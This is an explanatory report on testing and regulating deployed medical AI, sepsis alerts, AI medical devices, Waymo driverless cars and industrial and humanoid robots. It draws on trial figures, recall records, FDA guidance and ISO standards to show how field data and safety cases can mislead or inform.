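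The data are also useful for off-policy evaluation because the researchers set the probability of each prompt, so hidden confounding can't affect the choice. However, estimating the effect of following a new policy for all 150 decisions in the month would be as unstable as with hospital records.

This design works best when the outcome appears quickly and a wrong action does little harm. It can miss delayed harms, such as people deleting the app because of frequent prompts. The design would be much harder to justify for vasopressors, because a random dose every four hours could be dangerous.

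### A hundred prescriptions, then five hundred

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health, a New York company, can prescribe acne creams to new patients. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports a starting price of $4.99 a month and three stages of review by physicians. The system usually makes one decision per patient instead of a long series, but developers could release a dosing policy in similar stages. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, gives the numbers of prescriptions, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the reviews:

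1. For the first 100 prescriptions, two physicians must approve each one before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. Up to the 500th, the system issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them afterwards, every week.
3. After that, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every reported adverse event.

The system can leave the first stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and never misses a *hard stop*, a condition such as pregnancy that rules out a prescription.

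If reviewers recognise every serious error, these are the chances that they will see at least one:

| True rate of serious errors | In the first 100 prescriptions | In the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The true rate of serious errors could still be 3% after 100 prescriptions without one, and 0.6% after 500. The monthly checks add evidence slowly. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and made one serious error per 1,000, checking a 10% sample would catch about one in ten of those errors. The rest would be found only if someone reported them.

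These bounds may be acceptable for acne creams, because patients can usually stop using one that irritates their skin. They would not be acceptable for a vasopressor policy, where 0.6% could mean six in every thousand patients receiving a dangerous dose. The Utah office is likewise less willing to test systems whose errors would cause more severe or less reversible harm.

Reviewers will also miss some errors because they rely on the photographs and answers the patient gave. If a pregnant patient answers that she isn't pregnant, both the system and the physician may approve a cream she should not use. Agreement with physicians shows that the system interprets this information much as they do, but it doesn't measure whether patients get better.

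Physicians also disagree with each other. A system that agrees with physicians on 95% of cases is doing well if two physicians agree on 90%, but if they agree on 99%, the system disagrees with them five times as often as they disagree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* therefore asks companies to report both how often physicians agree with the system and how often they agree with each other. In another Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Early data from the State of Utah show that clinicians agree with that system about as often as with each other.

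Doctronic's pilot also shows why the total number of cases can be misleading. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions, so 240 blood pressure renewals and ten antidepressant renewals could have been enough for both kinds of drug. Utah now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance.

### When a better policy makes the team worse

*Over-reliance* means following a system's advice without checking it enough. In the insulin trial, doctors accepted 752 of 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. The acceptance rate alone can't show whether the advice was good or the doctors had stopped examining it closely. A hospital could find out by including a few deliberately wrong dose recommendations in a simulated ward round.

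Doctors can also improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. Its recommendations were better than the original clinicians' decisions overall, but it did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions to make with its advice. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. This comparison doesn't show that the advice helped, because it doesn't include physicians working without it.

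The form of the advice also affected physicians' choices. Those who received a less prescriptive version chose the best treatment only 42.9% of the time, so a hospital that redesigns the screen may change the quality of treatment without changing the policy.

Improving a policy can increase the number of errors that reach patients. Suppose a policy recommends a dangerous dose in 2% of cases and doctors catch 83% of these errors. Then 3.4 dangerous doses per thousand cases reach patients. If a new version halves the error rate to 1%, but doctors trust it more and catch only half of its errors, 5 per thousand reach patients. Testing the policy alone would show the lower error rate but miss this increase, which would appear in a test of doctors using the policy.

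Because doctors use the policy to treat patients, a trial has to test the doctors and the policy together. It should record the dose the doctor first intended, the dose the policy recommended and the dose the patient received. Researchers can then tell whether a harmful dose came from bad advice the doctor accepted or good advice the doctor rejected. They should also repeat the measurements after several months, when a long run of good advice may have made doctors less careful.

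## What deployed systems reveal about earlier tests

Everyday use soon produces more cases than a trial can, so its records can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. Only 75 patients in the insulin trial received AI-recommended doses, and a large hospital could exceed that number within weeks. The sepsis dosing policies have no record of everyday use yet. In medicine, the nearest evidence comes from sepsis alerts and other AI devices. Among robots, driverless cars have the best-documented record.

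### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold.

An *external validation* tests a model on patients who were not in its developer's own tests. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites four, one from 2021 and three later, in which the first version of Epic's sepsis model was poorly calibrated and poor at telling who would develop sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs (0.5 is no better than chance) between 0.47 and 0.83 in external validations.

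Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the alert may come too late to help. The comparison also used outcome labels not based on clinical criteria, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals. A silent trial at each hospital could have exposed these faults if it had used a clinical definition of sepsis and counted only scores from before doctors began to act.

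Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version. Wong and colleagues compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The second version sent the alerts and the first ran silently in the background. They set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

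| Range across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at all four health systems, and its results were in line with Epic's own tests (0.83 to 0.86). But the score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than expected, or send many more false alarms.

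The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour, before staff had the blood count that the model needs. Of every 1,000 patients at the University of Michigan, about 59 had sepsis, and the study excluded about 18 of them for this reason. The model flagged about 25 of the other 41, along with about 160 patients who did not develop sepsis. It therefore gave an early warning for only about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

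Once an alert is in use, it can also affect the data used to judge it. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could appear correct because it had prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch to the new version, which suggests that the switch had little effect of this kind. The study was not designed to show whether the alert saved lives.

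### Lower mortality with another alert

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which began at Johns Hopkins University, has more favourable results. Staff at five hospital sites used it for two years in more than 760,000 patient encounters, including more than 17,000 with patients who developed sepsis. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports that patients received treatment nearly two hours earlier on average and that in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 18%. Staff evaluated 89% of the alerts.

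The article doesn't describe the comparison group, which makes the 18% figure hard to interpret. If the group consisted of patients whose alerts staff had not acted on, for example, the difference could partly reflect how busy the wards were or how obvious the symptoms were. One of the article's main sources founded the company that develops the system. The results are encouraging, but a randomised trial would provide much stronger evidence that the alert caused the fall in deaths.

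TREWS and Epic's models are alert systems rather than control policies. They flag a patient and leave treatment to staff, so a false alarm mainly wastes attention, whereas a wrong dose can harm the patient directly and changes the conditions for the next dose. Some of the lessons still apply to a dosing policy because it would rely on similar records. It too could have to act before a laboratory result is available, or work differently in a hospital with different practices.

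### Which medical devices manufacturers recall

Most AI-enabled medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an existing device and doesn't require prospective tests on people. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, about half of the approved devices had a reported clinical performance study, and only 2% of those studies were randomised trials.

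*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. A prospective study might well have found faults that emerged so soon. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

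A second study makes that link less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. They had also recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. After adjusting for this and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated the one-year recall risk for a typical device at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, with uncertainty intervals that overlap almost completely. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may explain part of their result.

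The two studies also suggest which kinds of tests were missing. In Lee and colleagues' data, 109 of the 182 recall events involved diagnostic or measurement errors, which external validation might catch. In Ren and colleagues' data, the most common problem reported for recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected. Testing in a simulated ward with ordinary users could reveal that problem, which accuracy tests on stored data can't detect.

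### Injury reports after an update to a surgical tool

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its maker added machine learning in 2021, about three years after the device went on sale. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, compares the reports that the FDA received before and after the change. The FDA received eight before it, including one about an injury, and has received at least 100 since, which describe injuries to at least ten people. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing.

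Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

The counts alone can't settle the dispute, because nobody can calculate a rate without knowing the number of operations. Reports rose from about 2.7 a year to about 25, roughly nine times as many. If surgeons also used the system in nine times as many operations, the rate of reports did not change. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report more. The FDA warns that its reports often lack detail, sometimes describe the same incident twice, and cannot establish blame by themselves.

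A bench test could have provided more direct evidence. Engineers could put an instrument at known positions inside a model head, measure the error in the displayed position, and repeat the test after every software update. Larger errors after the AI update would support the patients' claims. Otherwise, the cause might be how surgeons used the display, which a simulated operation could test.

Reports about other devices are just as hard to interpret. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event and no patient was harmed. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images of fetuses, had labelled body parts wrongly. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. Reuters found 1,401 reports about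 all listed AI devices from 2021 to October 2025, but only about 115 clearly mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. Unlike a sepsis alert, the software that drives them is a control policy. Through June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers in the same areas. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

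| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, so the size of each reduction depends heavily on the human rate. The reduction also varies by crash type, from 97% for single-vehicle crashes to 48% for front-to-rear collisions.

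*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), broadly supports the overall result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 64. The crash rate was 68% lower than for human drivers, and the injury crash rate was 81% lower. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. In San Francisco, the reduction was 35%, far below Waymo's figure of 90% for injury crashes. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both can be correct.

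### The same mistake in spring and autumn

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in the Phoenix area drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone, and this happened five more times on 19 April. The Washington Times (2026) reports that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began updating their software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

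The failures returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none involved a collision or injury. Soon afterwards, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a state spokesman cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, despite the corrective steps after May.

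Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It also issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and by 30 November Waymo had no fix for that problem beyond keeping the cars off freeways.

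Waymo says it evaluates every new version of its software before release, but that process did not prevent these failures. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2026), published for the June recall, gives two possible causes, which call for different tests. If a car fails to recognise a construction zone, testers can find the fault by running its perception software on recordings of many closures. If a car gives too much priority to avoiding other hazards, it may recognise the closure and still drive in. Exposing that fault requires testing the whole driving system, for example in a simulation where a lorry merges beside the cones. After the June update, testers could have replayed the spring incidents with different cones, signs and traffic to check whether the fix worked more generally.

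Other recalls also involved specific situations that testers can stage. The tests in this table are suggestions:

| Recall | What the cars did | A test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moved off before a school bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm | Track trials in which the bus waits for different lengths of time |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for possibly impassable floodwater on faster roads | A simulator search over water depth, speed and visibility |
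| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Track trials with different gestures, clothing and lighting |

The first two descriptions come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### How a good average can coexist with a repeated failure

Suppose a car meets a closed lane once every 100,000 miles, enters it one time in five, and injures someone in one of every 100 entries. In a million miles, it would meet ten closures, enter two and cause 0.02 injury crashes. This would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.69 injury crashes per million miles, still about 82% lower than the rate for human drivers. Yet the car would enter a fifth of the closed lanes it met, and much of the danger would fall on construction workers.

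Waymo's published average doesn't reflect the freeway failures at all, because Waymo had too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison and included only surface streets. A passenger who took the 82% as evidence about a freeway trip would be relying on tests from different conditions, which is a case of distribution shift.

Cars running the same software can also make the same mistakes. If one Waymo car misreads a row of cones, others are likely to do the same, whereas human drivers may well differ. This may be why several Waymo cars entered closures on the same day in April, May and November. The lack of injuries in the 11 autumn incidents provides little reassurance, because even if the incidents were independent, the chance of an injury in each could be as high as 24%.

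### Why field data can mislead

NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment, because crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82% less common, and Waymo did not adjust those figures.

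Crash counts are also hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, but IIHS notes that other companies do not, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. Similarly, researchers can't tell from the eleven entries into closed lanes how often the cars make this mistake, because they don't know how many closures the cars encountered.

Software changes faster than evidence about its safety accumulates. Waymo's crash figures combine all the software versions it has used. If a new version doubled the injury crash rate over its first 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes to the existing total of roughly 183, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82.1% to 81.5%. A developer would need to track each version separately to detect this, but a single version may not drive enough miles to reveal a change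 in rare crashes. Hospitals have a similar problem with Epic's model, because each hospital can adjust its own copy.

The choice of comparison group can also change the result. Waymo's human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That average works for comparing the taxis with today's traffic, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional driver needs a different comparison. Waymo says that no public mileage data exist for such drivers. It cites an insurance study of 25 million miles, which found that its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than newer ones, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

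### Injuries from other robots

Driverless cars are the best documented deployed systems, largely because regulators require crash reports. California has required them since 2014 and NHTSA since 2021. There is much less evidence about humanoid and warehouse robots. The studies of robot arms and humanoids described in earlier sections measured performance in tests, not injuries in everyday use.

Injury counts are hard to interpret without knowing how long people spent near the robots. Suppose a warehouse records three robot injuries in a year. If its staff spent 300,000 hours within reach of the robots, the rate is one injury per 100,000 hours. If the robots work behind fences and staff enter only for 3,000 hours of repairs, the rate is one per 1,000 hours, a hundred times as high.

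Regulators can also act on near misses, as California did when Waymo vehicles had entered closed lanes but had not hurt any workers. To respond as early, a warehouse would need to record emergency stops and harmless contacts as well as injuries, along with the software version each robot was running.

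## What regulators and standards ask for before use

Regulators set conditions that a system must meet before use, and they can also restrict it afterward, as California did when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after cars had driven into closed lanes. The conditions for use affect which of the tests described so far a developer has to run. Several of the most relevant documents are still drafts or do not apply yet.

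### What the FDA recommends for AI devices

For a dosing policy sold in the United States, the closest document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before they sell a device that uses AI. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts finishing it on the agency's second-priority list for that year. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October. As of December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have published a final version. Even final guidance only makes recommendations, and manufacturers can meet the law in other ways.

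The FDA recommends that manufacturers plan a subgroup analysis before the study starts. The analysis should generally cover sex, age, race and ethnicity, as well as the hospital, the equipment and, where relevant, the user's skill. A group has to be large enough for a proper statistical test only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients. If reviewers accepted 20 patients with kidney disease as reasonable, and none of them received a dangerous dose, the true rate of dangerous doses in that group could still be 14%.

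The FDA's draft guidance suggests assessing uncertainty by repeating measurements to see how much a device's outputs vary. That suits a device that measures something, but a dosing policy that always gives the same dose for the same inputs would show no variation even if the dose were wrong. The draft also recommends that manufacturers explain any calibration of the model's output and lists calibration analysis as a possible test for devices that predict patient outcomes.

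For performance testing, the FDA recommends independent data that the developers have not seen, success criteria fixed in advance, and a justification of the sample size. Manufacturers should explain any differences between the version they tested and the version they release. If a clinician makes the final decision, manufacturers may need to compare clinicians working with and without the device. The simulated-ward and bedside studies of the AI Clinician began to explore this comparison. The manufacturer proposes the success criteria, so the draft guidance doesn't specify how rare a dangerous dose must be. For devices that adjust treatment automatically, it refers to separate guidance on closed-loop control.

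Monitoring after sale is mostly optional. The FDA acknowledges that tests before sale may not control every risk, but it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that take the 510(k) route. One group complained that the draft encourages monitoring without requiring it or explaining the mechanisms, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The trade group AdvaMed, by contrast, argued that existing quality rules are enough and that duplicating them could harm both safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive.

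### Updating a policy after approval

When a manufacturer retrains a dosing policy, the old test results may no longer apply. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, finalized in August 2025, offers a way to handle this. A *predetermined change control plan* describes which changes the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, according to another law firm, Ballard Spahr.

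The plan's reliability depends on its test. Suppose the plan allows the manufacturer to release any retrained version that recommends no dangerous dose for 300 simulated patients. A version that recommends a dangerous dose for 1% of patients on average would pass about 5% of the time. If the manufacturer trained ten such versions, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each attempt.

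Some tests are also much easier to repeat than others. Rerunning a proof or a simulator search takes little more than computing time. Conformal thresholds need new episodes from the new policy, and a randomised trial with 6,300 patients in each group is too large to repeat for every update. One solution is to let the original trial cover only small changes, for example by requiring the new version to stay within one dose level of the version in the trial. But small changes could still add up over several updates unless each new version is compared with the one in the trial.

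### How independently a device acts

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and comments closed on 19 October. The paper proposes judging risk on two scales. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first, which concerns how independently the software acts. The right-hand column applies them to sepsis:

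| What the software does | A dosing policy at this level |
|---|---|
| Informs without directing an action | Shows how blood pressure may respond to each dose |
| Directs an action | Recommends one dose to the doctor |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Sets the pump once a doctor approves |
| Acts by itself | Changes the pump without approval |

The second scale is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice can also rank high, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's example of advice on adjusting long-acting insulin. By that reasoning, a vasopressor policy would rank high on this scale even if it only made recommendations.

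*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a definition of generative AI that covers models that produce content such as text and images. A policy that picks one of 25 doses would probably fall outside this definition, and it is unclear whether a robot's motor commands would count.

The proposed tests are nonetheless closer to what a learned policy needs than those in the 2025 draft. Manufacturers would first run benchmarks chosen from ten kinds, including performance in subgroups, consistency over repeated runs, and calibration, where false confidence counts as a safety failure. They would then confirm the results by one of five methods, which include tests on past patient data, silent trials and, for some devices, prospective studies.

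The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, supports this trade, arguing that a study before sale tests one fixed version, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. That argument is strongest when harm is frequent and easy to recognise. If a dosing policy raised sepsis mortality from 21% to 23%, a hospital network would need about 3,300 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with an ordinary significance test, even if it knew its earlier rate exactly. By then, about 66 more patients would have died than under usual care.

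The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. Some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

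### Rules for robots and their surroundings

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker sells it. Part 2 covers the *application*, which includes the gripper, the objects it handles, the bench and the people within reach. The same arm might therefore be acceptable for sorting foam balls but not knives.

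The revision incorporates an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, which set limits for contact between robots and people. For a hand trapped against a surface, the force limit is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. There is a separate limit on pressure. An engineer testing a robot arm on a dummy hand can use these limits to decide which contacts count as harmful.

This approach works best when someone can describe the application in advance. A vision-language-action model accepts new instructions, so a worker could switch the arm from handling balls to handling knives with one sentence. The company installing the arm would have to restrict the instructions the model accepts or assess the risk from the most dangerous object within reach.

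A learned policy is also poorly suited to being the part of the system that keeps people safe. Safety functions on industrial robots commonly have to meet *performance level d*, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, a developer who relied on operation alone to show this would need three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for one robot. Developers therefore usually rely on a separate, simpler system, such as a laser scanner that stops the arm whatever the policy does.

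The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" if they perform a safety function. A robot arm whose policy only picks parts while a conventional scanner protects people would probably avoid this requirement. An arm that relies on a learned detector to stop might need the assessment, although its maker could argue that a network that stops learning before sale isn't self-evolving. A factory that buys an arm can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties if it retrains the arm in a way the manufacturer did not foresee and this adds a risk that calls for new protective measures.

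The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. Developers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check their data for bias, keep logs, provide for human oversight and meet suitable levels of accuracy. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage. The agreement leaves AI requirements for machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation.

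### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

An arm bolted to a bench usually has brakes that clamp when the power goes off, so cutting the power stops it, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright. Suppose a humanoid weighs 70 kilograms, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, and is leaning by 2 degrees when its motors lose power. If it topples without bending, it will be leaning by about 25 degrees after one second. The full fall releases about 600 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from six metres. The falling robot can also hit someone standing beyond the reach of its arms.

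Stepping and then crouching is safer, but it works only if the motors, sensors and balance controller keep running. If that controller is a learned policy, the emergency stop depends on the component that may have just failed. Testers would therefore also have to test the stop after a push or with a sensor missing.

ISO 25785-1 is intended to set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. It appears to still be a draft as of December 2026. Until the standard is finished, a factory can keep people farther from a humanoid than its full height, but then the robot can't work beside them.

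### A safety case for the robot arm

Standards leave developers to combine many kinds of evidence into one decision. A *safety case* does this by stating a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect the two. Nuclear and railway engineers have long used them. Suppose a developer wants to show that an arm makes harmful contact with a person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would overturn it |
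|---|---|---|---|
| People reach into the arm's path in at most 1 episode in 100 | Two months of video from the bench | Workers keep their present habits | Workers start to trust the arm and reach in more often |
| The scanner misses at most 1 hand in 1,000 | 3,000 trials with dummy hands and no misses | The dummies represent real hands, sleeves and gloves | A miss with a glove that nobody tested |
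| If the scanner detects a hand, the arm stops in time | A proof of the speed limit and measured braking distances | Hands move at up to 2 metres per second and parts weigh up to 1 kilogram | A faster hand or a heavier part |

If every missed hand led to harmful contact, the rate would be at most 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. That is a tenth of the target rate, and showing it took 3,000 trials instead of the 30,000 needed to test the whole claim directly. But if workers began reaching in once every five episodes, the bound would rise to 1 in 5,000, twice the target, even with the same robot. The multiplication also assumes that workers reaching in and the scanner missing a hand are independent events. If workers reached in mostly at dusk, when the scanner was least reliable, the true rate could be higher.

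None of these claims depends on how the policy chooses its movements, so the developer could retrain it without repeating all the work. The dosing policy has no equally simple safeguard, because a fixed maximum dose can prevent an overdose but not an underdose.

The person writing a safety case usually wants the system approved, so they can easily overlook the last column. A reviewer who doesn't work for the developer should try to fill it in independently, then look for evidence that anything listed there has already happened.

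### Six gates, and failures that staff can undo

*Foundation model-enabled healthcare robots* (2026), a perspective article in *npj Health Systems*, proposes a framework of six safety gates, with checks throughout a robot's life. It covers robots that use large general-purpose models to interpret speech, images and sensor readings and to decide how to act. According to Nandi (2026), in *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*, the safeguards include mandatory encryption, access controls and activity logs. They also include tests that try to trick the model with misleading text, images and sound, and further checks while the robot is running.

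The proposal addresses deliberate attacks, which most of the tests described so far do not. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 is valid only if dangerous conditions arise by chance, but an attacker can look for those conditions and create them every time. For attacks, falsification is therefore more informative than an average failure rate, if the search includes the inputs an attacker could change.

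The evidence for such robots is still thin. According to Nandi, the clearest medical example is SRT-H, which performed the clipping and cutting stages of gallbladder removal by itself on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. Eight successes in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of 31%.

In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose that a robot's authority should also depend on what happens when it fails. They ask whether staff can detect the failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat its effects, and whether the possible harm has a limit. A robot that turns patients in bed might succeed in 999 of 1,000 attempts and still be unsuitable for frail patients if the one failure is a fall that breaks a hip. The hospital could restrict it to other patients, have it redesigned, or refuse to use it. Liu and Liu describe their framework as conceptual and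 say it needs empirical validation.

### Too vague or too slow

Developers complain that the rules don't specify what they must do. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not say how much scrutiny each level of risk would require, and that formal policy could be months or years away. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but says manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them.

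In the Shanghai insulin trial, doctors accepted 98.9% of the learned policy's recommendations. Such a system formally directs an action and leaves the decision to a doctor, but in practice it sets nearly every dose. A manufacturer could reasonably classify it at either level, and the two levels might require very different tests.

The other complaint is that heavier requirements would keep useful systems from patients. The Chamber warns that a badly designed framework could delay access and discourage investment, and Innolitics says the cost of gathering evidence before sale can bankrupt a company. These groups have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but delay can harm patients. If the dosing policy really lowered mortality from 21% to 19%, a year's delay would lead to 20 more deaths for every 1,000 patients it would have treated. Releasing it a year early would cause the same number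 of extra deaths if it raised mortality to 23%.

Which risk is greater depends on how likely the policy is to help, which can't be reliably estimated from past records. Clearer rules could shorten the delay without lowering the standard, because a company that knows which trial the FDA will accept can avoid first running one it won't. A staged release, like Utah's for acne prescriptions, can also shorten the wait when mistakes are easy to correct.
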